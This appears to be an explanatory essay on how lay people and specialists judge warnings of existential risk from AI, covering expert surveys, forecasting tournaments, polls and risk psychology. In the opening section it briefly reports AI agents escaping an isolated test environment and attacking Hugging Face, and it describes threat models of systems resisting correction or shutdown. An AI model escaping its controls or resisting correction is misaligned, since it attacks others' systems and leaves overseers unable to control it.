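# How the public judges warnings of existential risk from AI: attention, noise and credibility

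## What is a non-expert being asked to judge?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or permanently and severely reduce people's power over their own future. For a long time, mainly a small group of philosophers and computer scientists discussed the idea. Since 2023 the general public has debated it too. Heads of AI companies, prizewinning scientists and politicians take sides, and pollsters ask ordinary people how likely they think it is and how much it worries them. Most respondents have no training in the subject and cannot work out the answer on their own.

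The leading AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform humans at nearly all intellectual work. People who warn of existential risk mainly fear that such a system could pursue aims its makers never intended, and that nobody could then correct it or switch it off. They also warn that someone could use AI to make a weapon, or that rival firms and states could hand more and more decisions to machines and be unable to take them back. Warning of existential risk is a much stronger claim than predicting a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists surveyed in three rounds in late 2025 judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But the study counted any outcome with at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, and Covid-19 exceeded both thresholds.

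The best-known public form of the warning is a single sentence. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who run two of the companies building the technology. In the preamble, which appears in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that they kept the statement short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion. But the sentence gives the lay reader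 no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would come about, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign it.

Individual specialists have since offered estimates, but these are hard to compare because they differ in the outcome, period and conditions they cover. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in protest at the danger. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists some of the estimates that circulated afterwards. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), put the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% and gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates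 or slows the technology. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research non-profit, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Nobody can check these claims against experience. An insurer can price the risk of a house fire because houses have burned before, but no machine has ever ended or subjugated a species, and the argument concerns systems that nobody has yet built. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the domain as one of "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies", meaning that forecasters learn late, if ever, whether they were right, and few earlier events are good proxies for the distant one. Some partial evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems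 that carry out tasks on their own) escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to a Czech news report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The incident shows that AI systems can escape their controls, but not whether a far more capable system could do so in a way that nobody could reverse. On that question, a lay person has little choice but to judge the people making the claim.

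### Five ways to choose between experts

Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice who cannot become an expert can justifiably trust one of two rival experts over the other. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

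Arguments give a non-expert only limited help. Goldman separates exoteric statements, which an outsider can verify, from esoteric ones, which only people inside the field can, and he notes that an outsider may understand an esoteric statement without being able to tell whether it is true. Much of the case for AI risk is esoteric in this sense. The idea that a system cleverer than its makers might resist correction is easy to follow, but hardly anyone can assess whether today's training methods tend to produce such a system. A novice can still watch a debate and notice that one side keeps rebutting the other's points without being rebutted itself. Goldman accepts this as a sign of greater expertise, though he treats it with caution because practised debaters can look better informed than they are.

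Counting heads seems more promising, and here he does some arithmetic. Suppose a novice learns that expert X believes a hypothesis H, and then that expert Y believes it too. By Bayes' rule the two opinions together should multiply the novice's odds on H by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)\; P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)\; P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

where X and Y now stand for the facts that each expert believes H. If Y repeats whatever X thinks, Y's agreement is certain whether H is true or false; both right-hand terms equal one, and only X's opinion counts. The same holds for a less slavish Y who is no likelier to side with X when X is right than when X is wrong. To put invented figures on it: the novice starts at 10%, and each expert is three times as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. One expert's belief lifts the novice to 25%, and a second, independent expert's to 50%. If the second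 is a mere follower the figure stays at 25%, and a hundred more followers leave it there.

How signatories formed their views therefore matters more than how many of them there are. Goldman thinks that people in the same field very commonly share influences, and this can be as true of sceptics of AI risk as of believers. Chatbots are an extreme case of shared influence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models, the systems behind chatbots, answered a question that AI researchers had answered in a survey. These models learn from human writing, including the debate about AI risk, so a chatbot's answer of "10%" is not independent evidence.

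A non-expert can't choose between the sides by comparing credentials. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their part in inventing deep learning, the technique behind current AI, yet Hinton and Bengio warn of catastrophe while LeCun says he is not worried. It is also unclear which credentials are relevant, because being good at building a system is different from being good at predicting its effects on the world.

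Interests are easier for outsiders to find out about. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Critics of the AI companies similarly suspect that talk of extinction advertises the power of the product, or builds support for rules that only a few large firms could meet. The blog Astral Codex Ten replies in detail that researchers without company ties worry as much as those with them. Ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Coxon likely gave up millions of dollars in equity when he left.

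That is good evidence of sincerity, but the blog claims it shows more. Goldman's worry also applies to sincere people, and to whole research communities that overstate their evidence because their funding depends on it. Organisations that exist to reduce AI risk have that incentive too. LeCun, for his part, runs a $3 billion AI company. SMARTmania describes an interview in which Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her salary.

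Goldman puts most hope in track records. Only an astronomer can say today whether an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether the prediction was right. Over the years, outsiders can learn who predicts eclipses well. They can't check predictions of extinction this way, because nobody will be alive to confirm them if the pessimists are right, and if humanity is still here in 2100, the pessimists can reply that the danger was real and that precautions or luck averted it. Outsiders can check only the same people's shorter-range forecasts, and must then assume that skill at these carries over to predicting extinction.

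*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to this whole line of work, expresses doubt that such cues reliably take a novice from uncertainty to a better justified judgement. This doubt seems at least half right for AI risk. Goldman's criteria give a novice reason to discount fame and sheer numbers, but they do not show which side to believe.

### How far the specialists disagree

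AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For its fourth round, in December 2024, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It released the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, 2,052 people replied, about 10%, and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. One question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

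*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording of the same question and its results from the 2023 round, a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean has since risen by about two points, and the median has doubled to 10%. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%, and only 51% of the new answers were at or above 10%. The spread of answers matters more than the change in either figure. In 2023, individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

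It is unclear how well the 10% represents expert opinion. Nine in ten of the people invited did not answer, and the survey team warns that the sample does not represent all AI experts and probably underweights researchers at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he thought they presupposed the existential-risk point of view, as he explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Nobody knows how many others declined for the same reason, but if some did, the results lean towards people who are worried.

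A team at University College London avoided leading questions by asking an open one: "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports on 3,718 answers from researchers in more than 90 countries, which the team sorted by hand. Only 3.4% named existential risk, too few for the top ten. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%). Karanam sees this as a corrective to the headlines, but her categories are narrow. She counts "alignment and control" (4.0%) and human "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, though both are close to what AI Impacts asked about. Combined with existential risk, they would reach at most 8.4%, just behind misinformation.

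The two surveys can also be reconciled, because a researcher can think that AI has a 10% chance of ending human control over the future and still worry most about the frauds and fake videos that are certain to come. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports both views in a small October 2026 poll of 103 researchers. Almost two thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but most thought the chief dangers came from what people do with the technology.

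Surveys collect people's first answers, whereas the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was meant to find out what happens when people with opposed views have to argue. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes how 169 forecasters made estimates, explained them and tried to persuade one another over several stages. Some were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or related subjects. Others were superforecasters, who had predicted accurately in earlier tournaments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as much. Both figures are below the survey's 10%, but the forecasters were estimating only the risk of extinction, and only up to 2100.

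Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially moved the other in months of debate, even with money on offer for persuading others. They suggest that people look for confirmation of what they already think when a forecast is so long-range that no result can embarrass them. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

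Participants who discussed the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also cited slow comment threads, mostly anonymous teammates and fatigue as more mundane reasons. The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement has long treated AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19%. A different selection of experts might have produced a different gap between the two groups.

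Short-range results have not settled the disagreement. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's nearer questions were known. The two groups had done about equally well, and both had underestimated progress in AI. The most and least worried forecasters had largely agreed about the near future, so these results were never likely to provide an easy test of who is right about 2100.

### What judging well can mean

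If the best-informed people's estimates differ by a factor of eight after months of argument, and by far more in open surveys, there is no known right answer against which to check a member of the public who says 1% or 20%. Any criticism of the public's judgment therefore has to be about how people form and use their opinions. Three tests of this are possible, and specialists can fail them too.

One test is whether answers are consistent across questions. Extinction from AI cannot be likelier than extinction from all causes together, and a person should express the same belief however the question is asked. Lay answers can change enormously when a survey asks for odds instead of percentages. But AI Impacts found a similar fault among researchers. Their median date for an even chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, while their median date for an even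 chance that every occupation can be automated was 2098. Differences in definition explain part of this gap at most, and the survey team does not claim to understand the rest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the gap in the 2023 round at more than 69 years. Before calling the public incoherent, a critic should ask whether specialists would answer the same pair of questions more consistently.

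Another test is sensitivity to evidence. An opinion should shift when something relevant happens, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but not when a tenth outlet repeats the same press release. By Goldman's formula, the tenth report adds nothing unless its writer had some chance of catching an error in the first. The test is hard to apply because people who don't change their minds may have good reasons. A forecaster who had heard every argument before the tournament began had no reason to change a forecast when an opponent repeated them. But it is fair to expect people to be able to name, in advance, an event that would change their minds.

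The last is that how much people want done about a danger bears some relation to how likely and how grave they think it is. People with low estimates can still favour action. In the tournament, both groups favoured putting more resources into AI risk despite their disagreement, and a superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38% can defend that by pointing to the size of the loss. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of ending humanity but ranks it below road repair may believe that no policy could change the odds, or that others are already dealing with it. If they can offer no such reason, the 10% is weak evidence of what they believe.

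## How worried is the public, and what do the polls measure?

Between February and October 2026, pollsters asked Americans at least six times whether AI might end humanity or turn on it, and the results varied widely. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of registered voters polled by the magazine The Argument called extinction by AI likely.

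Other results fall in between. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll that Public First ran for Politico. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers the newest poll, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. YouGov polled people about technology in general, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers harm short of extinction. The sample size and dates for the Quinnipiac poll come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

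| Poll | Dates (2026) and sample | What people judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 18 February–1 March; 2,177 adult citizens | Concern that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race on Earth | 41% concerned (14% very, 26% somewhat, before rounding); 45% not |
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June; 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
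| Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September; 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% "moderate" |
| CBS/YouGov, in CBS News | 16–18 September; 2,051 adults | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry; even more worry that people will use AI to harm others |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September; 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned; 25% not |
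| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | Published in October; adults on Ipsos's KnowledgePanel | How great the risk is that the growth of AI leads to human extinction | 33% "high risk" |

Most of the 46-point gap between 27% and 73% probably comes from differences between the questions. Sampling error cannot explain it, since these polls have margins of error of two to four points. Timing may explain some of it, because The Argument finished its poll on 3 June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. But Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and the share expecting more harm changed little, reaching 53% in September. If the summer's alarming news hardly changed that answer, it probably did not triple the fear of extinction either.

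### One belief, several answers

A respondent who believes that AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity would probably tell Quinnipiac that she is concerned, because a 5% chance of everyone dying is worth being concerned about. On Public First's scale, she would pick "moderate" or perhaps "significant". If The Argument asked whether extinction is likely, she would say no. If everyone in a country shared her belief and answered honestly in the same way, the three results would be 100%, 100% and 0%.

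How concerned people say they are is therefore a poor guide to how likely they think extinction is. In its first poll on the subject, in April 2023, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about "the possibility" that AI would wipe out the human race. Some people will answer based on how likely they think that is, but others will say "very" because it would be so bad, even if they think it unlikely. Quinnipiac's question is even easier to agree with, because respondents need only be concerned that *future* systems *could potentially threaten* human survival, and many of the specialists who put the risk at 1% could say yes to that.

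Another problem is that words such as "moderate" and "high" have no agreed numerical meaning. A patient would call a 1% risk of dying in a knee operation high, while a gambler would call a 1% chance of winning low. Psychologists have studied this vagueness for decades. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022), a study of how speakers of different languages put probabilities into words, cites work from 1986 on measuring the vague meanings of such terms. Public First's labels may also mix probability with severity, since "almost certain" can only describe a probability, but people may call a risk "significant" because the loss would be huge.

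Politicians and officials are no more precise. In the podcast episode *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, recalled an exchange between a New York Times journalist and Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. As Karger paraphrases it, Khan said that she had to be an optimist about extinction from AI. When the journalist asked whether that meant no chance at all, she replied that it was not zero, maybe 15%. She offered this as an optimistic estimate, but it is five times the median estimate of the AI experts in the institute's tournament.

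The headlines also depend on how many of the milder answers a journalist adds in. Public First's 63% and Quinnipiac's 73% both include middling answers. If only the stronger answers count, 38% are "very concerned" in Quinnipiac's poll, 37% call the risk "almost certain" or "significant" in Public First's, 33% call it "high" in the ABC poll and 27% call extinction likely in The Argument's. These figures are much closer together and suggest that around a third of Americans take the possibility seriously enough to choose a strong word for it. But the closeness is partly luck, since "very concerned" and "likely" aren't equivalent, and YouGov's 14% who are very concerned about "a technology" fall well outside the range.

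The number of options also affects answers to policy questions. Public First asked people to choose between two positions, and 48% said that AI is good enough and that development should be paused, while 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Presumably, many people who choose a pause over continued development would prefer something milder.

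### Aliens and acts of God

A YouGov poll of 1,000 adult citizens in April 2023 is a useful check on all such figures because it asked about AI alongside eight other ways humanity could end, and asked both how likely each was and how much it concerned people. The poll was taken a few months after ChatGPT appeared, so its levels are a poor guide to opinion in 2026. For six of the nine causes, the shares who found each one at least somewhat likely, and the shares who found it at least somewhat concerning, were as follows.

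| Cause of extinction (US, April 2023) | At least somewhat likely | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| An act of God | 62% | 42% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| A global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| An alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

In this poll, a quarter of Americans said it was at least somewhat likely that aliens would wipe out humanity. Some no doubt meant it, but survey respondents also tend to go along with what a question suggests, and asking about an alien invasion in the same tone as a pandemic implies that it is a reasonable thing to expect. The 44% for AI must include some answers of this kind. It probably doesn't include many from people who worry about everything, because only 10% of respondents were concerned about all nine causes, compared with 46% who were concerned about AI. Some of that 10% may also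 be sincere pessimists.

The act of God shows the same split as Khan's 15%, with a fairly high perceived likelihood but less worry. The share of the public who thought it likely was 20 points higher than the share who were concerned about it, perhaps because some believers do not dread the end of the world. AI, by contrast, ranked higher for concern (fifth of the nine causes) than for likelihood (seventh).

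YouGov also found a logical inconsistency in people's answers. Early in the survey, before naming any cause, it asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it, although anyone with that worry also has a reason to worry about the end of the human race in general. YouGov calls this the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a specific story as likelier than the general outcome it belongs to. The label fits likelihood better than concern, since a vivid cause can reasonably stir more feeling than an abstract possibility. But the likelihood answers also seem inconsistent, because only 51% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years from any cause, while 70% thought nuclear weapons were likely to end it. Both figures make sense only if many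 people were unsure about the next thousand years or expected nuclear weapons to end humanity after that.

In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, fewer than the 46% who in 2023 were concerned that AI would. This doesn't show that fear had fallen, because the phrase "a technology" gives people nothing to picture. Nuclear weapons are a technology too, and two thirds of Americans had been concerned about those.

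When people must choose among causes instead of rating each one, few give the less serious answers. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) showed 1,128 adult citizens a list of eleven possible causes of human extinction and asked them to pick up to three as the most likely. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%), a meteor or asteroid (22%) and robots or AI (16%). A zombie apocalypse got 3% and alien invasion 2%. AI's share was also far below the 44% it got on the earlier list, but choosing is a harder test than rating, because a person may think AI is a real danger and still put nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic ahead of it.

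However, YouGov found the same level of concern, 46%, in two polls that asked about AI differently. The first, of 20,810 adults earlier in April 2023, asked about AI straight after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics complained that this had primed people to worry. In the second poll, YouGov moved that question to after the ones about extinction, listed AI with the eight other causes, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. YouGov changed several things at once, and their effects could have cancelled out, but the matching results make it unlikely that question order explains the whole figure.

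The second poll did include a survey experiment. YouGov randomly assigned people to one of three questions about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. With no arguments given, 57% supported a pause. Support was 61% when the question mentioned the technology leaders who had called for one, and 60% when it also quoted their critics. Only about 330 people answered each version, so differences this small could be due to chance. Most people seem to have had an attitude to the proposal that one more sentence of argument did not change, but they have a much weaker grasp of very small probabilities.

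### Two per cent, or one in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute showed how weak that hold is in a survey it ran alongside its 2022 tournament. It recruited 912 people through Prolific, a website where members take part in paid studies. Williams, who wrote up the tournament with the institute, describes them as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. They first gave their estimates as percentages, and the median answers were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance from AI. These answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he first wondered whether the institute had learned anything by asking specialists.

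The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again, using a different form that first showed them ten events with known probabilities. For example, a coin lands tails 1 time in 2, lightning kills 1 person in 300,000 over a lifetime, and 1 newborn in 10 million becomes president of the United States. Respondents filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

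The second AI estimate is 600,000 times smaller than the first, a difference large enough to change almost any policy decision that depends on the estimate. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 160 million lives, and a chance of 1 in 30 million amounts to about 270.

Both the percentages and the odds have weaknesses as measures of opinion. People who think something is possible but very unlikely tend to write 1 or 2 when asked for a percentage, because they seldom use anything smaller in daily life. Karger suspects that many respondents don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. With the odds, the institute changed both the form of the answer and the examples, so nobody can tell from this test which change affected the answers. The examples also encourage small numbers. When the institute removed the most extreme ones in a follow-up,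 several people chose whatever was now the lowest number on the list. Karger said that they might be badly calibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they meant the latter, "1 in 30 million" was just the lowest answer they were offered, and it would be wrong to use it in a calculation.

The "1 in X" form can also confuse readers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against asking people to compare such figures, because some people think a larger denominator means a larger risk, and so judge 1 in 700 to be more likely than 1 in 500. Someone who made this mistake on the institute's form would have written a larger X to express greater fear. The paper recommends giving the same number in several forms, for example "5%, which means five people out of every 100".

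Percentages also vary from one survey to the next. In an earlier American survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%. The median was more than seven times that of the institute's graduates, and neither group had read about lightning before answering. The two samples differed, but the gap between the most common answer and the median suggests that answers also varied widely within the American sample.

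The public fails the consistency test badly, and it is unclear whether specialists would pass. When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the second form of the question on experts or superforecasters. Their answers would probably change less than the public's, because superforecasters are used to small probabilities and many experts had settled on a figure before the tournament. But the public's answers differed by a factor of 600,000, so specialists' answers could change much less and still be inconsistent. The specialists' medians also came from answers given as percentages.

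Researchers can at least test which form works better on small probabilities that are already known. They can ask people how likely lightning or a falling fridge is to kill someone, vary the form, and see which version brings the answers closest to the true figure. Karger described an experiment of this kind, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, in which some forms had produced more accurate answers than others, though it had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people by then. Even with a good result, researchers would have to assume that the form that works best for risks like lightning also works best for extinction, for which there are no statistics.

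### When nobody mentions AI

All the figures so far come from polls that mentioned AI to respondents or showed it on a list. Rethink Priorities instead used an open question in Britain, asking 1,452 adults between 31 July and 2 August 2024 to write down three things they thought most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. It used a language model to sort the answers into categories, checked the sorting by hand and weighted the results to match the adult population. Climate change came first (58%), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroids (25%). About 9% named AI, roughly as many as named natural disasters (10%).

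In 2023, YouGov gave the British public a list to choose from, and about 17% picked robots or AI. Seeing the option therefore seems to double the share who choose it. The true effect may be larger, because nearly everyone in the unprompted survey gave three answers, while people given YouGov's list picked about two on average. Fewer answers per person should make each item less common in YouGov's results. Climate change was less common there, at 38%, but AI was more common.

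Rethink Priorities offers two explanations. The idea may not occur to people but seem plausible once someone raises it. Or it may occur to them, but they leave it out for fear of looking silly until its presence on an official list makes it respectable. The survey can't separate these explanations. If the first is right, the polls partly create the belief they report, whereas if the second is right, polls that don't mention AI miss a belief people already have.

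When the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, asked similar open questions, about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI. All of these surveys predate the incidents and warnings of summer 2026, so more people might name AI now. Rethink Priorities points out that such answers show that a person thought of a risk, but not how likely they think it is.

### Comparisons that hold up

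If a respondent tends to agree with any statement, or reads "high risk" to mean 10%, that habit will affect every item in a list, so it distorts the difference between two items much less than the level of either. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions and 54% of growing economic inequality, compared with 33% for extinction. YouGov's March survey had the same pattern, with 84% concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, but 41% about the end of the human race. Whatever people mean by "high risk" or "concerned", they apply these terms far more readily to everyday harms than to extinction.

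People also worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac made respondents choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS asked about each separately and found the same order. Because the two pollsters used different methods, their agreement on the order is better evidence than the percentages in either poll. It suggests that some of the 73% who worry about human survival are thinking of someone using AI as a weapon rather than a system that has escaped control.

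The order of the different causes of extinction is similarly stable. YouGov's polls in Britain in 2023 and America in 2025 produced the same order: nuclear war, climate change, pandemic, asteroid, AI. AI's share was 17% in one country and 16% in the other. But the order still depends on the type of question. An act of God ranked third for likelihood and sixth for concern, so a claim such as "AI ranks fifth" should state the question asked.

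Differences between groups can also persist when the question changes. In 2023, 60% of American adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. In 2025, when people were asked to choose up to three causes, the figures were 21% and 11%. Both groups' figures were lower by almost two thirds, but the ratio between them was still about two to one. Using AI does not seem to reassure people. In 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never did, although age may explain part of this difference if users were younger. The age gap does not extend to every opinion about AI. CBS reports that views in its September 2026 poll did not closely follow age.

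Polls reliably show a trend only when a pollster repeats the same question to the same kind of sample. The 46% concerned about AI in 2023 can't be used to show a rise to 73% in September 2026 or a fall to 41% in March 2026, because both later figures come from differently worded questions. YouGov labels its pick-up-to-three question a tracking question, meaning one it repeats at intervals. A new round in late 2026 could show whether the share choosing AI has moved from 16% since the attack on Hugging Face and the autumn's warnings.

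## Why are unprecedented disasters hard to judge?

In the 2026 polls, Americans were far more likely to fear AI-assisted hacking and job losses than extinction, and they have seen hacking and job losses before. Since the 1970s, psychologists have proposed several mechanisms to explain why people judge new and extreme dangers differently from familiar ones. Some are supported by decades of consistent results, while others have held up poorly when other laboratories repeated the experiments. Nearly all the evidence comes from hazards other than AI, so applying these mechanisms to AI requires inference.

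### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the late 1970s, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power first, while professional risk assessors ranked it 20th. The assessors considered X-rays riskier than the League members did, ranking them 7th rather than 22nd.

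Lay people knew that nuclear power caused few deaths. When the researchers asked for the number of deaths in an average year, the League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of all 30 items. They still called it the riskiest because they could imagine a year in which it killed a huge number of people. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths and differed from the lay rankings partly because lay people also took "risk" to cover how bad things could get, whether those exposed had chosen the danger and whether anyone could control it.

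To find out which qualities mattered, the researchers used what they called the psychometric approach, asking people to rate each hazard on a series of scales. Many of the ratings rise and fall together, and statistical analysis reduces most of the scales to two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and potentially catastrophic. It scores high on unfamiliarity if they see it as new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science. Dread better predicts how risky people consider a hazard and how strictly they want governments to regulate it. Slovic (1987) argued in *Perception of risk* that health and safety regulators need to understand how people think about risk, or well-intended policies may fail.

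Extinction by AI would score near the top on both dread and unfamiliarity, while a chatbot that helps with homework would score low on dread and become less unfamiliar every year. The psychometric approach therefore predicts that people will use AI calmly and still call its worst outcome frightening.

Researchers in many countries have since found similar dimensions. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that the strong correlations come from averaging everyone's ratings of each hazard, and that the same scales explain only about a fifth of the differences between individuals. If he is right, dread can explain why the public as a whole fears nuclear power more than X-rays, but it does little to explain why one person fears AI and her neighbour doesn't.

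### What comes to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic. In an experiment they published in 1973, people each heard a list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Of 99 people who then said whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names, which were easier to remember.

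Nobody can remember a human extinction, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, cite an argument that this leads people to neglect new kinds of risk and rare, very large catastrophes. Fiction does offer many examples of AI catastrophe, from *The Terminator* to *The Matrix*. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think these films help audiences picture a loss of control but also make it seem like a matter for superheroes. They expect real, recent harms to influence audiences more, and point to press stories in August 2025 about young people who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Online searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at about that time.

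Some evidence suggests that real cases matter most. In 2012 Thorsten Pachur, Ralph Hertwig and Florian Steinmann compared several explanations of how students judged the risk of various causes of death. The number of cases among people the students knew predicted their judgments best. By that standard, even the attack on Hugging Face was remote for most Americans, which may be one reason why answers to Quinnipiac's question about everyday harm hardly changed over the summer.

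Dread should raise people's estimates of AI risk, while availability should lower them because there are no real examples to recall. Novelty can have both effects, because an unfamiliar hazard is less likely to come to mind but seems more alarming once people think about it. Research on dread and availability does not quantify how much either affects beliefs about AI, so nobody can combine the two effects to conclude that the public is too worried or too calm.

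### Large numbers and small odds

Human extinction would kill everyone, but people's reactions to a disaster grow much more slowly than the number of victims. In an American study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average offer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. Critics replied that nobody actually had to pay, and that the survey also described the three numbers as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of all the birds. Respondents who thought in proportions would therefore have considered all three problems small.

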